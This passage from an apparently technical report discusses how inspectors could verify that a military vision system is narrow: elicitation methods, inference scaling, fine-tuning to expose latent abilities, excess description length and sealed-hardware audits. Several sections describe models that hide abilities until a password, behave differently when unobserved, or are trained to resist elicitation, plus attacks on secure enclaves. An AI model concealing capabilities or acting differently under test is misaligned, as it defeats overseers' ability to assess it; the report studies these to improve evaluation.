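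Measured gains from elicitation vary widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software repairs from 33 to 62.2 percent. Starace tested five newer models, each with three scaffolds, on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

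A software fault had hidden half of the effect for Opus. The fault mainly affected runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and counting the affected runs as failures reduced the difference from 28 points to 14. The 28-point figure also has weaknesses, because the simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the others and all the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. A scaffold that forced them to plan may have made up for the missing reasoning.

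METR found almost no benefit from replacing an adequate scaffold with a highly developed one. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on long software tasks, using its own general scaffolds and the commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. When METR resampled the results, Anthropic's product beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples and OpenAI's did so in 14.5 percent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model stayed within 8 percentage points across scaffolds, while the number of tokens (words and word fragments that the model reads and writes) per solved task varied up to 40-fold. An inspector should therefore try two or three competent scaffolds, but need not spend months looking for a perfect one.

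Small losses from several poor choices in a test's setup can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine factors, such as the choice of tools and scaffold, that each preserve 90 percent of a model's performance. If the losses multiply independently, only 39 percent remains, though they acknowledge that in practice a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. They also found that only 21.2 percent of the full papers they checked on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. An owner who cites published failures to show that a model cannot do something may be citing tests that were poorly set up to draw out that ability.

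### More attempts and longer reasoning

A model that fails a task once may succeed if it can try again or work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using five sets of hard tasks. The models had up to 30 million tokens per run and five runs per task. In each run, a model could submit up to 999 answers, either without feedback or being told after each submission whether it was correct.

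Repeated submissions raised scores in every case. They added 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it.

These figures credit a model if any of its answers was right, and an inspector who does the same must raise the baseline for guessing. If the chance of a lucky answer is *c*, the chance of at least one in *k* independent attempts is

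1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

A system guessing at random between two vehicles will be right at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. With 32 vans and ten attempts, it will be right at least once 27 percent of the time. Telling the system when it is wrong is even riskier, because if it remembers its wrong answers, it can find the right van by elimination. Inspectors can avoid both problems by scoring only the system's final answer or its most frequent answer.

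Longer reasoning helped on some tasks far more than on others. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath. On one of the two sets of software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. The largest gains have come on tests of hacking skill. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, testing twelve task families with 100 items each and five runs per item would cost $60,000.

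An inspector looking for breadth can usually use much less computing time. In AISI's and METR's data on hacking and software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Reading a sign or adding two numbers takes a person seconds, so these tasks should need few tokens. The inspector needs a large token budget only if the parties' list includes long jobs, such as planning a supply route across a whole region.

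A model may be able to do a job but get stuck at a login page or an anti-robot check, and testers can clear such obstacles by hand. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. The test cost about $1,000. Development took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Human help makes it harder to separate the agent's work from the tester's, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every intervention. An inspector should also require that no intervention carry information about the answer.

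### Reading a curve of score against effort

Inspectors can plot the results to see whether more effort still raises the success rate. The horizontal axis shows effort, for example in tokens, on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by ten. The vertical axis shows the share of runs that have succeeded by that point. Suppose that out of five runs at a task, three succeed, after 1 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and two never do. The curve jumps to 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 percent at 3 million and 60 percent at 20 million. Averaging over many tasks smooths the curve.

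If a system's score is still rising with the computing budget when testing ends, the score is only a lower bound on the system's ability. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau, with gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

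A flat curve needs more care. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, 0.3 points is one or two runs, so luck can decide whether a curve counts as flat. A limit on time or steps can also flatten a curve artificially.

The height of the plateau also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models leveled off on a simulated 32-step network attack. They think the old model had reached the limit of its ability, while the new one had already completed most of the steps.

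Even a real plateau shows only that one method has stopped improving results. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added just 0.3 points. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best, the pass rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. An inspector who had seen only the first curve might have wrongly concluded that the models had reached their limit. In *The Elicitation Game*, a similar curve for prompting would have stayed low on the hardest coding models, although fine-tuning later recovered the ability.

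New methods can also raise an older model's score without retraining. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In results published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues found that its score on Humanity's Last Exam was still rising at 5 million tokens, almost 80 times the usual budget, when the model was told after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, the score had already leveled off. The extra correct answers extended a known ability rather than revealing a new kind of skill. AISI lists new agent software and new elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after release. A certificate of narrowness should therefore be dated and list the methods that inspectors tried.

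### How far this gets with System B

Most of these methods assume a model that can hold a conversation, which System B cannot do.

| Method | What an inspector can do | Where System B's interface gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing faults | Compare its vehicle-finding with the owner's figures | Hardly at all |
| Avoiding refusals | Replace orders on the board with plain labels, such as "target: truck" | A refusal still looks the same as inability |
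| Rewording | Paint the task in other words, languages and layouts | The text must survive the camera software |
| Worked examples | Put small pictures of solved boards in the same photograph | There is room for only a few |
| Scaffolds and tools | Split a task over several photographs and use each box to choose the next | System B cannot take notes or call a tool, so the inspector's software does much of the thinking |
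| Repeated attempts | Photograph the board again from other angles | An identical photograph will normally produce identical boxes |
| Longer reasoning | Nothing | The network processes each photograph once and writes no intermediate steps |
| Human help | Move the board closer or improve the light | The helper must not hint at the answer |

The draft claim for System B allowed inspectors fifty worked examples, a number better suited to a chatbot. If the network accepts images of 640 by 640 pixels, fifty examples and the question would need a grid of eight columns and seven rows. Each picture would then be about 80 pixels wide, too narrow for a readable sentence and two vehicles. With five examples and the question in a grid of three columns and two rows, each picture would be about 213 pixels wide, which may be enough for a few large words.

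Inspectors can still draw an effort curve for System B by counting wordings or photographs instead of tokens. If the curve stays at the guessing rate after sixty wordings, they need to know whether the network or its interface is responsible. To help find out, they can test a reference system twice, once with its original text output and once with a box-only output like System B's. Suppose the reference system names the right vehicle on 95 of 100 boards using text, but boxes the right one on only 50 using the box-only output. Inspectors could then learn almost nothing about System B's weights from its flat curve, even if they painted more boards.

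## Using fine-tuning to tell a hidden capability from a missing one

A flat effort curve for System B could mean that its network cannot read, or that it can read but the box-only output hides that ability. An inspector who is allowed to retrain the network can find out more directly by attaching a new output layer, training it on some boards with the right answers, and checking whether the score on fresh boards rises.

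A failed prompt shows only that one input did not elicit an ability. Fine-tuning adjusts the system's weights to improve its score. If the system still fails after training on the task, a better prompt is unlikely to have made it succeed, so an inspector can treat the score after training as a rough ceiling. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on what a model will do in use, and fine-tuning is the closest an inspector can come to measuring that bound.

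The flaw in using fine-tuning as a test is that enough training can teach a network almost anything, so a claim about the modified model must specify a limit on retraining. Redwood Research suspects that developers could train even GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt.

The useful measure is therefore how little training a system needs to show the ability. Someone who speaks good Russian after an afternoon with a phrase book must have known it already. Inspectors can track how many examples the system needs, how many weights have to change, or how much information it takes in. If all three are small, the ability was probably latent, meaning already in the weights but not visible in ordinary use. If they are large, the training probably taught it.

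The point at which fine-tuning starts to teach a new capability, rather than reveal a hidden one, depends on the task. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared training on correct answers with methods that use none. When the training set grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, the lead of training on correct answers grew too. According to the post, this is probably because the larger runs taught the model something new.

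### How few weights have to change

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained a few randomly chosen weights and left the others fixed. Training 10 to 100 weights produced up to half of the score gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands produced 95 percent of it. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 30 to 80 percent, half the gain would bring it to 55 percent.

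The share of the gap that training closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained weights grew. This pattern held across language models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models, across tasks in different formats and subject areas, and when the models had more computing time to answer.

A hundred weights stored at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little space for a vocabulary or the rules of algebra, so a model that improves greatly after such a small change must already have had most of what it needed.

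In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, that controlled preset changes throughout the network of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized Chinese language model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems it tries, raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised the score to only 83 percent.

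These results cover only math, and a model that starts at 76 percent already shows much of its ability. But they show that the amount of change needed depends on the training method and the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Meta's Llama models to reach the same score, perhaps because Qwen's original training included similar problems. An inspector who set a limit using one family could misjudge a system built on the other.

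The effect of fine-tuning also depends on a model's size, and a drone's computer can run only a fairly small model. Gan and Isola (2026) found that many of the weight settings close to a large pretrained model's own are good at particular tasks, while such settings are rare around small models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked examples recovered much of the reasoning performance of a model with 32 billion parameters. The same training helped the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters little or made them worse, even though they got better at predicting the text of worked solutions they had not seen. An inspector should therefore check the score on the actual task and compare System B with a general model of about the same size.

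Training only a small share of a network's weights doesn't prove that the capability was already there. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze networks with random weights, which had no learned capabilities, and trained only small add-on modules holding 0.5 to 40 percent of the parameters. On nine benchmarks, the networks reached 96 to 100 percent of the performance of fully trained ones. In a network with 900 million parameters, even 0.5 percent is 4.5 million numbers, which is enough to add a new capability. An inspector who trains a few percent of a network's weights needs to know what the same training would do for an untrained network.

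### Measuring how much the network learned

An inspector can estimate how much useful information the network gained from its training, rather than counting weights or examples. *Bits That Count* (2026), an ICML paper, does this with a measure called excess description length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

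The measure is based on the network's loss, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the right answer. In bits, the loss is −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability assigned to the right answer. A network that guesses among four answers assigns the right one a probability of 25 percent and has a loss of 2 bits. If it assigns 87 percent, the loss is 0.2 bits.

Inspectors record the loss on each training example just before the network learns from it. When training is over, they measure the average loss on new test items and subtract it from each recorded loss. The sum is the excess description length:

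EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*)

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before any training, ℓₙ is the loss on the last example before the final update, and *L* is the final test loss.

Suppose inspectors train two networks on 100 boards, each of which asks for one of four vehicles, and both finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. The first network's losses are 2.0 on the first board, 0.3 on the second and 0.2 on the other 98. Its total is

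(2.0 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.2) + 98 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 1.9 bits

The second network improves evenly from 2.0 to 0.2, so its average loss is 1.1, and its total is

100 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 90 bits

The two networks end up equally good. The first needed little more than one board, so it probably already had the ability before fine-tuning, while the second needed all of the boards and probably learned it during fine-tuning.

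One example can have such a large effect because it shows the network which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4," "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2." A single solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted. This helps a network that can already add, but it does not teach addition.

But a low total does not prove that a network has a latent ability, because a network that learns nothing also has a low total. If its loss stays at 2.0 throughout, its total is zero. Inspectors must therefore compare the total with how far the loss fell. In both examples above the loss fell by 1.8 bits, and dividing the total by that fall gives about 1 for the first network and 50 for the second. This ratio is roughly the number of boards each network needed to learn the task.

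Stopping too early can also mislead. If inspectors train the same two networks on only ten boards, the slow learner has the lower total, because it has hardly learned anything yet.

| Training boards | Fast learner, total bits | Fast learner, bits per board | Slow learner, total bits | Slow learner, bits per board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 | about 1 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.019 | about 90 | about 0.9 |

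The trend in bits per board separates the two learners. It falls for the fast one, which has nothing more to gain from extra boards, and rises for the slow one. In *Bits That Count*, Donoway and colleagues report this contrast in experiments with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a latent ability often took only a few bits from a single example, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more.

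The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. Researchers taught a model multiplication and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The information thresholds were 10 to 100 times lower than without the multiplication training, and fine-tuning now looked like drawing out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. In another check, they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, and the total information measured fell to nearly zero. Inspectors could run this check on any system to make sure their calculation works.

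No universal number of bits separates a latent capability from a taught one, because the total depends on the training procedure. A higher learning rate, for example, can change both the early losses and the final one. Inspectors have to use the same procedure for every network they compare, and they should repeat it with the examples in different orders to see how much the result varies.

### Partial abilities and answer formats

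A real system may fall between the two cases. Compression might have left System B able to recognize digits but destroyed most of its ability to recognize letters. Its loss might then drop from 2.0 to 1.2 after one board and decline evenly to 0.2 over the other 99. The total would be about 51 bits, with 1.8 from the first board and about 49.5 from the rest. The early drop suggests that part of the ability was latent, and the long decline suggests that training supplied the rest. Testing digits and letters separately would show which ability was latent and which came from training.

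Teaching can also progress in jumps when a task has many pieces. If each board shows one random letter, a network needs about 100 boards on average to see all 26 letters. Until then, it cannot answer questions about the letters it hasn't seen. Donoway and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the information a network gains per example can rise during teaching.

Learning the answer format is easier to mistake for a latent ability. Suppose a new output layer can produce 32 different symbols, but only four of them are ever correct. At first, the network spreads its guesses evenly over all 32, for a loss of 5 bits. After one example, it might guess only among the four valid symbols, which lowers the loss to 2 bits, where it stays. The loss above that final level totals only 3 bits and has dropped sharply, but the network is still guessing. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring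 only the part of the output that contains the answer, or putting answers into a standard form first. Here, inspectors should compare only the probabilities of the four valid symbols from the start.

Fine-tuning also takes more examples when the test items have short answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on models that hide an ability until they receive a password, eight worked examples restored most of the hidden performance on math. Multiple-choice questions took more, because each one supplies only one token of information. Choosing one of four vehicles gives a similarly short answer, so inspectors should allow for more than eight boards before they conclude that an ability is absent.

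### Whether small weight changes reveal more than prompts

Inspectors cannot try every prompt, so they would like to know whether a little fine-tuning reveals at least as much capability as the prompts they never thought of would. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had gone through one of eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, in this case about hazardous biology.

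Che and colleagues tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or internal signals. On 64 of the 65 versions of the model, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompting methods. AISI then supplied another prompting method, whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

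The original model answered 70 percent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The best prompting method raised the score to only 28 percent, so an inspector limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best change to the model itself raised the score to 66 percent.

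Adding more prompting methods might not have helped much, because the success rates of those tested were closely correlated across the 65 versions, at between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The methods that changed the model correlated less strongly, both with prompting and with each other, so they added new information. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the strongest prompting method from the results of the others. When they used four prompting results as predictors, their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77. When the four could include results from changes to the model, the correlation rose to 0.83.

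These findings support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts could achieve, but with five exceptions in 65, it is not a guaranteed upper limit. All the versions also came from one model. Success in recovering answers on one biology test poorly predicted success on a different one, from AISI, so inspectors should fine-tune separately for each task family. The team repeated the comparison on nine models safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, though nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

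One unlearning method did resist most of the fine-tuning, and the best result against it was 36 percent. But the method had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. If a system fails even after fine-tuning, an inspector should therefore check that it can still do its declared job.

One of the tests also suggests how to distinguish knowledge a model already had from knowledge that fine-tuning added. Che and colleagues trained the models for a single step on 64 passages from biology papers chosen because they were not hazardous. For six of the eight unlearning methods, the score on hazardous biology rose by more than 25 percentage points. The passages were not supposed to contain the removed knowledge, so the models must have kept most of it. Inspectors could apply the same principle to System B by training it on boards with one set of words and testing it on boards with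 different words.

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to underestimate a system. Redwood Research warns that training on human demonstrations may fail when a model does best with strategies that people would not use, or when people cannot demonstrate the task well enough. This is a serious concern for advanced research tasks, but less so for reading a sign, which any inspector can demonstrate. Hofstätter and colleagues found that, for some models with artificially hidden coding abilities, only fine-tuning brought those abilities out. However, an owner who expects retraining can prepare for it.

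### The cost of restoring or adding an ability

How much retraining it takes to restore an ability depends partly on when the developer removed it. Che and colleagues studied unlearning applied after the main training, and could undo it within 16 training steps. Leaving the unwanted material out of the training data from the beginning works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the data this way, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. The researchers still considered that amount of retraining fairly small in absolute terms.

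*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared three ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. They did nothing more to one version, applied unlearning to a second after training, and regularly took steps during the training of a third that made it worse at predicting medical documents. They then trained each version on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model that had seen all the original text.

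| Version | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Medical text filtered out | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtered, then unlearned | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtered, and suppressed during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The filtered model caught up after training on another hundred thousand tokens, which is about as much text as a short book and 0.0005 percent of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in its original training. It had already learned a lot of related biology, and some medical text had probably slipped through the filter. Predicting medical prose is also probably easier than answering medical questions. A model that is already general can learn a neighboring subject quickly, so catching up after brief retraining is not proof that an ability was there before.

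The third version needed 20 times as much text as the first. An owner who wanted a general model to pass as narrow could in principle use similar training to make selected abilities harder to bring out with fine-tuning. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the original training, and suppression had much less effect on the model's other abilities. Testing many unrelated task families would make it harder to hide a general model this way, since an owner who suppressed all of them would lose most of the model's general ability.

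A state worried that a software update could enable an ability in a military system needs to know how much time, data and computing the update would take. Whether the ability was latent or taught hardly matters to that state. A network that can learn to read from a short book's worth of examples is a concern even if it could not read at all before.

### Testing Systems A and B

To use this method on the two vehicle recognizers, inspectors would train a new output layer on the signals just before the box-drawing stage. They would freeze all the existing weights, because changing them could teach the network to read. The new layer would choose among four vehicle names. Inspectors would train it on boards that name a vehicle in English, then test it on boards with new fonts and words.

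The new layer starts with random weights, so even a network that reads perfectly needs some examples before the layer can use the network's signals. The total in bits will therefore be higher than the 1.9 in the earlier example. To measure how much of the total comes from the layer itself, inspectors would add the same layer to two other networks and train it the same way.

One control is an untrained network with the same design as the system under test. The owner can produce it by resetting every weight to a random value, so inspectors don't need to see the design. The post *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes the ideal training set as one that makes the task clear to a person but is far too small to train a network from scratch. If the untrained network learns the task, the training set is too large or the boards reveal the answer, for example through their color.

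The other is a reference system, a known general model of similar size that inspectors have compressed and converted like System B. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Network | Score after 100 boards (guessing gives 25%) | Excess description length | Boards needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 25% | about 0 bits | never, with this layer |
| System A | 31% | 5 bits | more than 10,000 |
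| Known general model | 93% | 14 bits | 20 |
| System B | 84% | 30 bits | 70 |

System B learns almost as quickly as the general model, which is strong evidence that its network could already read. System A has a lower total than either because it learned very little. It does slightly better than the untrained network, since a detector that can recognize the outline of a truck can also pick up some letter shapes. The reference detector that inspectors train would show how large this advantage usually is.

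Testing with new words would make the result clearer. After training the network on "truck" and "bus," the inspectors could show it boards that say "lorry" or "camion," the French word for truck. A network that had only learned to match the shapes of the training words would have to guess. If it chose the right vehicle, it would have to know words the inspectors had not taught it.

If the new layer on System B scored no better than System A's, inspectors could also try retraining a small part of the network. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* why inspectors should limit this retraining. They gave five language models hidden habits, such as ignoring risks when nobody was checking their replies, and found that ten kinds of prompt could not distinguish them from ordinary models. Training a small share of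 the weights did, because the models with hidden habits picked up those habits faster. With too few trainable weights, none of the models learned anything, and with too many, they all learned and the difference disappeared.

The best range was usually between 3 and 25 percent of the trainable weights, but it varied by habit. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden habit or finds one that is not there, and they studied habits that models could already display, not missing abilities. Their results still suggest that inspectors can choose the limit by trying different amounts of retraining on their own general model and their own detector, then using the amount that separates the two most clearly.

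The parties should agree on that amount before anyone trains System B. The claim might be that a model still scores at most 10 percentage points above guessing after inspectors train one new output layer on up to 100 examples per task family. In the invented results, System A would pass at 6 points above guessing and System B would fail at 59.

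## Testing without access to the weights

Inspectors can't retrain System B's network without its owner's help, and a military owner will probably refuse to hand over the weights. The owner may only let inspectors send photographs and read the boxes the system returns. But it could compromise by keeping the weights and still letting inspectors learn far more than the boxes show.

### Three levels of access

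*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access that AI companies could give outside testers into three levels. The paper is about civilian models, but the levels also fit a military inspection.

| Level | What testers can do | Causes of failure this helps rule out for System B | Recommended time |
|---|---|---|---|
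| Black-box | Send inputs, read outputs and any written reasoning, switch off filters, and use a version without refusal training | Refusals and blocked inputs | At least 20 working days |
| Grey-box | Also see output probabilities and fine-tune the model on their own examples | Poor elicitation and a box-only output | At least 20 working days |
| White-box | Also read all internal signals and train the model toward any goal they choose | Some forms of concealment | More than 20 working days |

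This is a generous kind of black-box access. System B's owner would feed sharp photographs directly to the network and, if the contractor has one, supply a version that was not trained to ignore instructions written in images. If the network still boxed every vehicle, inspectors could rule out blurred lettering and probably a refusal as explanations, but not a poorly posed task or an output stage that hides what the network has learned.

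Grey-box access is enough for the retraining test. The owner could train a new output layer on the inspectors' boards and return only its answers, without handing over the weights. White-box access offers the best chance of finding deliberate concealment, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside team receiving it for a company's closed model.

They also want companies to tell testers about the training data, from a summary of topics at the lowest level to a detailed breakdown at the highest. An inspector of System B would most want to know whether the contractor started from a general model.

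The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025, AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. They think companies could offer grey-box access now, and suggest white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The decision whether a drone may stay in service is similar.

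The debate over access goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and coauthors, who argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat the main reasons. Testers can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which elicitation methods they try. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior.

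Later work has partly supported this argument. In the experiments on 65 versions of a Llama model, fine-tuning brought back knowledge that prompting could not. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, agree that access to a model's internals makes testing more efficient and robust, but say that tests of behavior do not strictly require it. They also object that the arrangements proposed in 2024 keep all testing on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch. For an inspector, the case against black-box access applies mainly when a model fails a test, since a success shows capability at any level of access.

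### What each side wants to keep secret

Weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the core of the product without paying to develop it. An adversary with System B's weights could also search for weaknesses on its own computers, trying thousands of camouflage patterns until the system no longer detected the trucks, and the owner would never know. The damage could extend beyond the drone if the same general model also sorts intelligence or plans supplies. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) cites earlier research by Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that inspections are more likely to reveal military vulnerabilities when a technology is deeply built into both civilian and military life.

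An owner also wants to hide how well its system performs, and even black-box tests can reveal that. To check that the test unit is not a weakened copy, inspectors have to see how many vehicles it finds. If they choose the photographs freely, they can also learn how dark it must be before the drone misses a tank. The two sides could limit what inspectors learn by using only photographs of obsolete vehicles parked in plain view.

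Inspectors need secrecy too, because an owner that records their test items can train the next version to ignore them. A set of photographs stops being secret the first time inspectors run it on the owner's computers, which is a problem if they want to reuse it after every software update. Some items might also reveal what the inspectors' government knows.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognized the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked. AI developers would not need such software, since they usually know when a test is happening. For similar reasons, ARC-AGI's creators gave OpenAI's o3 model only the "semi-private" items of their puzzle test and held back the fully private ones.

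The owner will want to watch the inspectors to make sure they are testing for reading and not searching for blind spots, but it cannot do this without seeing the boards. Secrecy can also make a test worse. After METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. A military owner has little reason to offer that help, so inspectors would lose less by keeping their methods secret from it.

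### Compromises short of handing over the weights

Arms inspectors once solved a similar problem with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable measurement. Each available compromise gives inspectors only part of what they could learn from the weights.

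The smallest concession is to reveal the probabilities behind each output. Suppose a language model gives the right one-word answer to a question 60 percent of the time. Inspectors who see only its answers need about 400 tries to measure that figure to within 5 percentage points, but they need only one try if they can see the probability. System B's confidence scores already give inspectors something similar, and its owner could add the scores of boxes that the software discards as too uncertain, which might show a weak response to the text. With a chatbot, inspectors could also read the written reasoning, which helps them distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, but System B doesn't produce any.

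Companies already provide both kinds of information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 164 of 710 model services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter returned probabilities. A model's owner takes some risk by sharing them, because researchers have used such probabilities to work out internal dimensions of commercial models.

Inspectors learn more if the owner trains the network on examples they supply. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune its models on their own data, so the method works commercially. In an inspection, though, the owner could train the new layer badly, or not at all, and report that the network failed to learn. To check for this, inspectors could put a word and a colored square on each board and ask the owner to train the new layer to output both. If it learned the colors but not the words, the inspectors would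 know that some training took place. But the owner would see every board, so it could still scramble the answers for the words alone.

A sealed environment could protect both sides' secrets. A trusted execution environment is a closed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of exactly which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype for AI tests. A test runs as follows:

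1. The environment starts from software that both sides have examined, and issues a signed statement that they can check.
2. The owner sends in the encrypted model, and the inspectors send in their encrypted test items and scoring code.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only a total score.
4. It signs a record that ties the score to a hash of the model and a hash of the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code.

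The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it in, and the compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the AI chip.

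Testing a compressed copy makes a false clearance more likely. System B is already small enough for a drone and processes each photograph only once, so speed and size would matter less. But inspectors would need a separate score for each task family, and they would also need to see some individual answers to check for grading faults. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a later version could include fine-tuning, but their prototype only ran tests.

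Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the computer. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's sealed environments that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that the attack can extract signing keys, which attackers can use to get around the protections on Nvidia's sealed AI chips. A state with stolen keys could produce a convincing record of a test that never happened.

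In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its product is not meant to stop such physical attacks. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that sealed environments are supposed to stop exactly these attacks. The objection matters in an inspection because the inspected state may well have the machine in its own building. Guarded data centers resist these attacks better, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), but that helps only if both sides trust the guards.

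*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes small computing clusters that rival states would secure together. It lists building them among the remaining tasks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the two states would have to agree on someone they both trust.

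### Checking that the tested system is the fielded one

Even a perfect test is worthless if the owner gives inspectors a different system from the one it flies. The owner could also pass the test with the real system and install a different network a month later.

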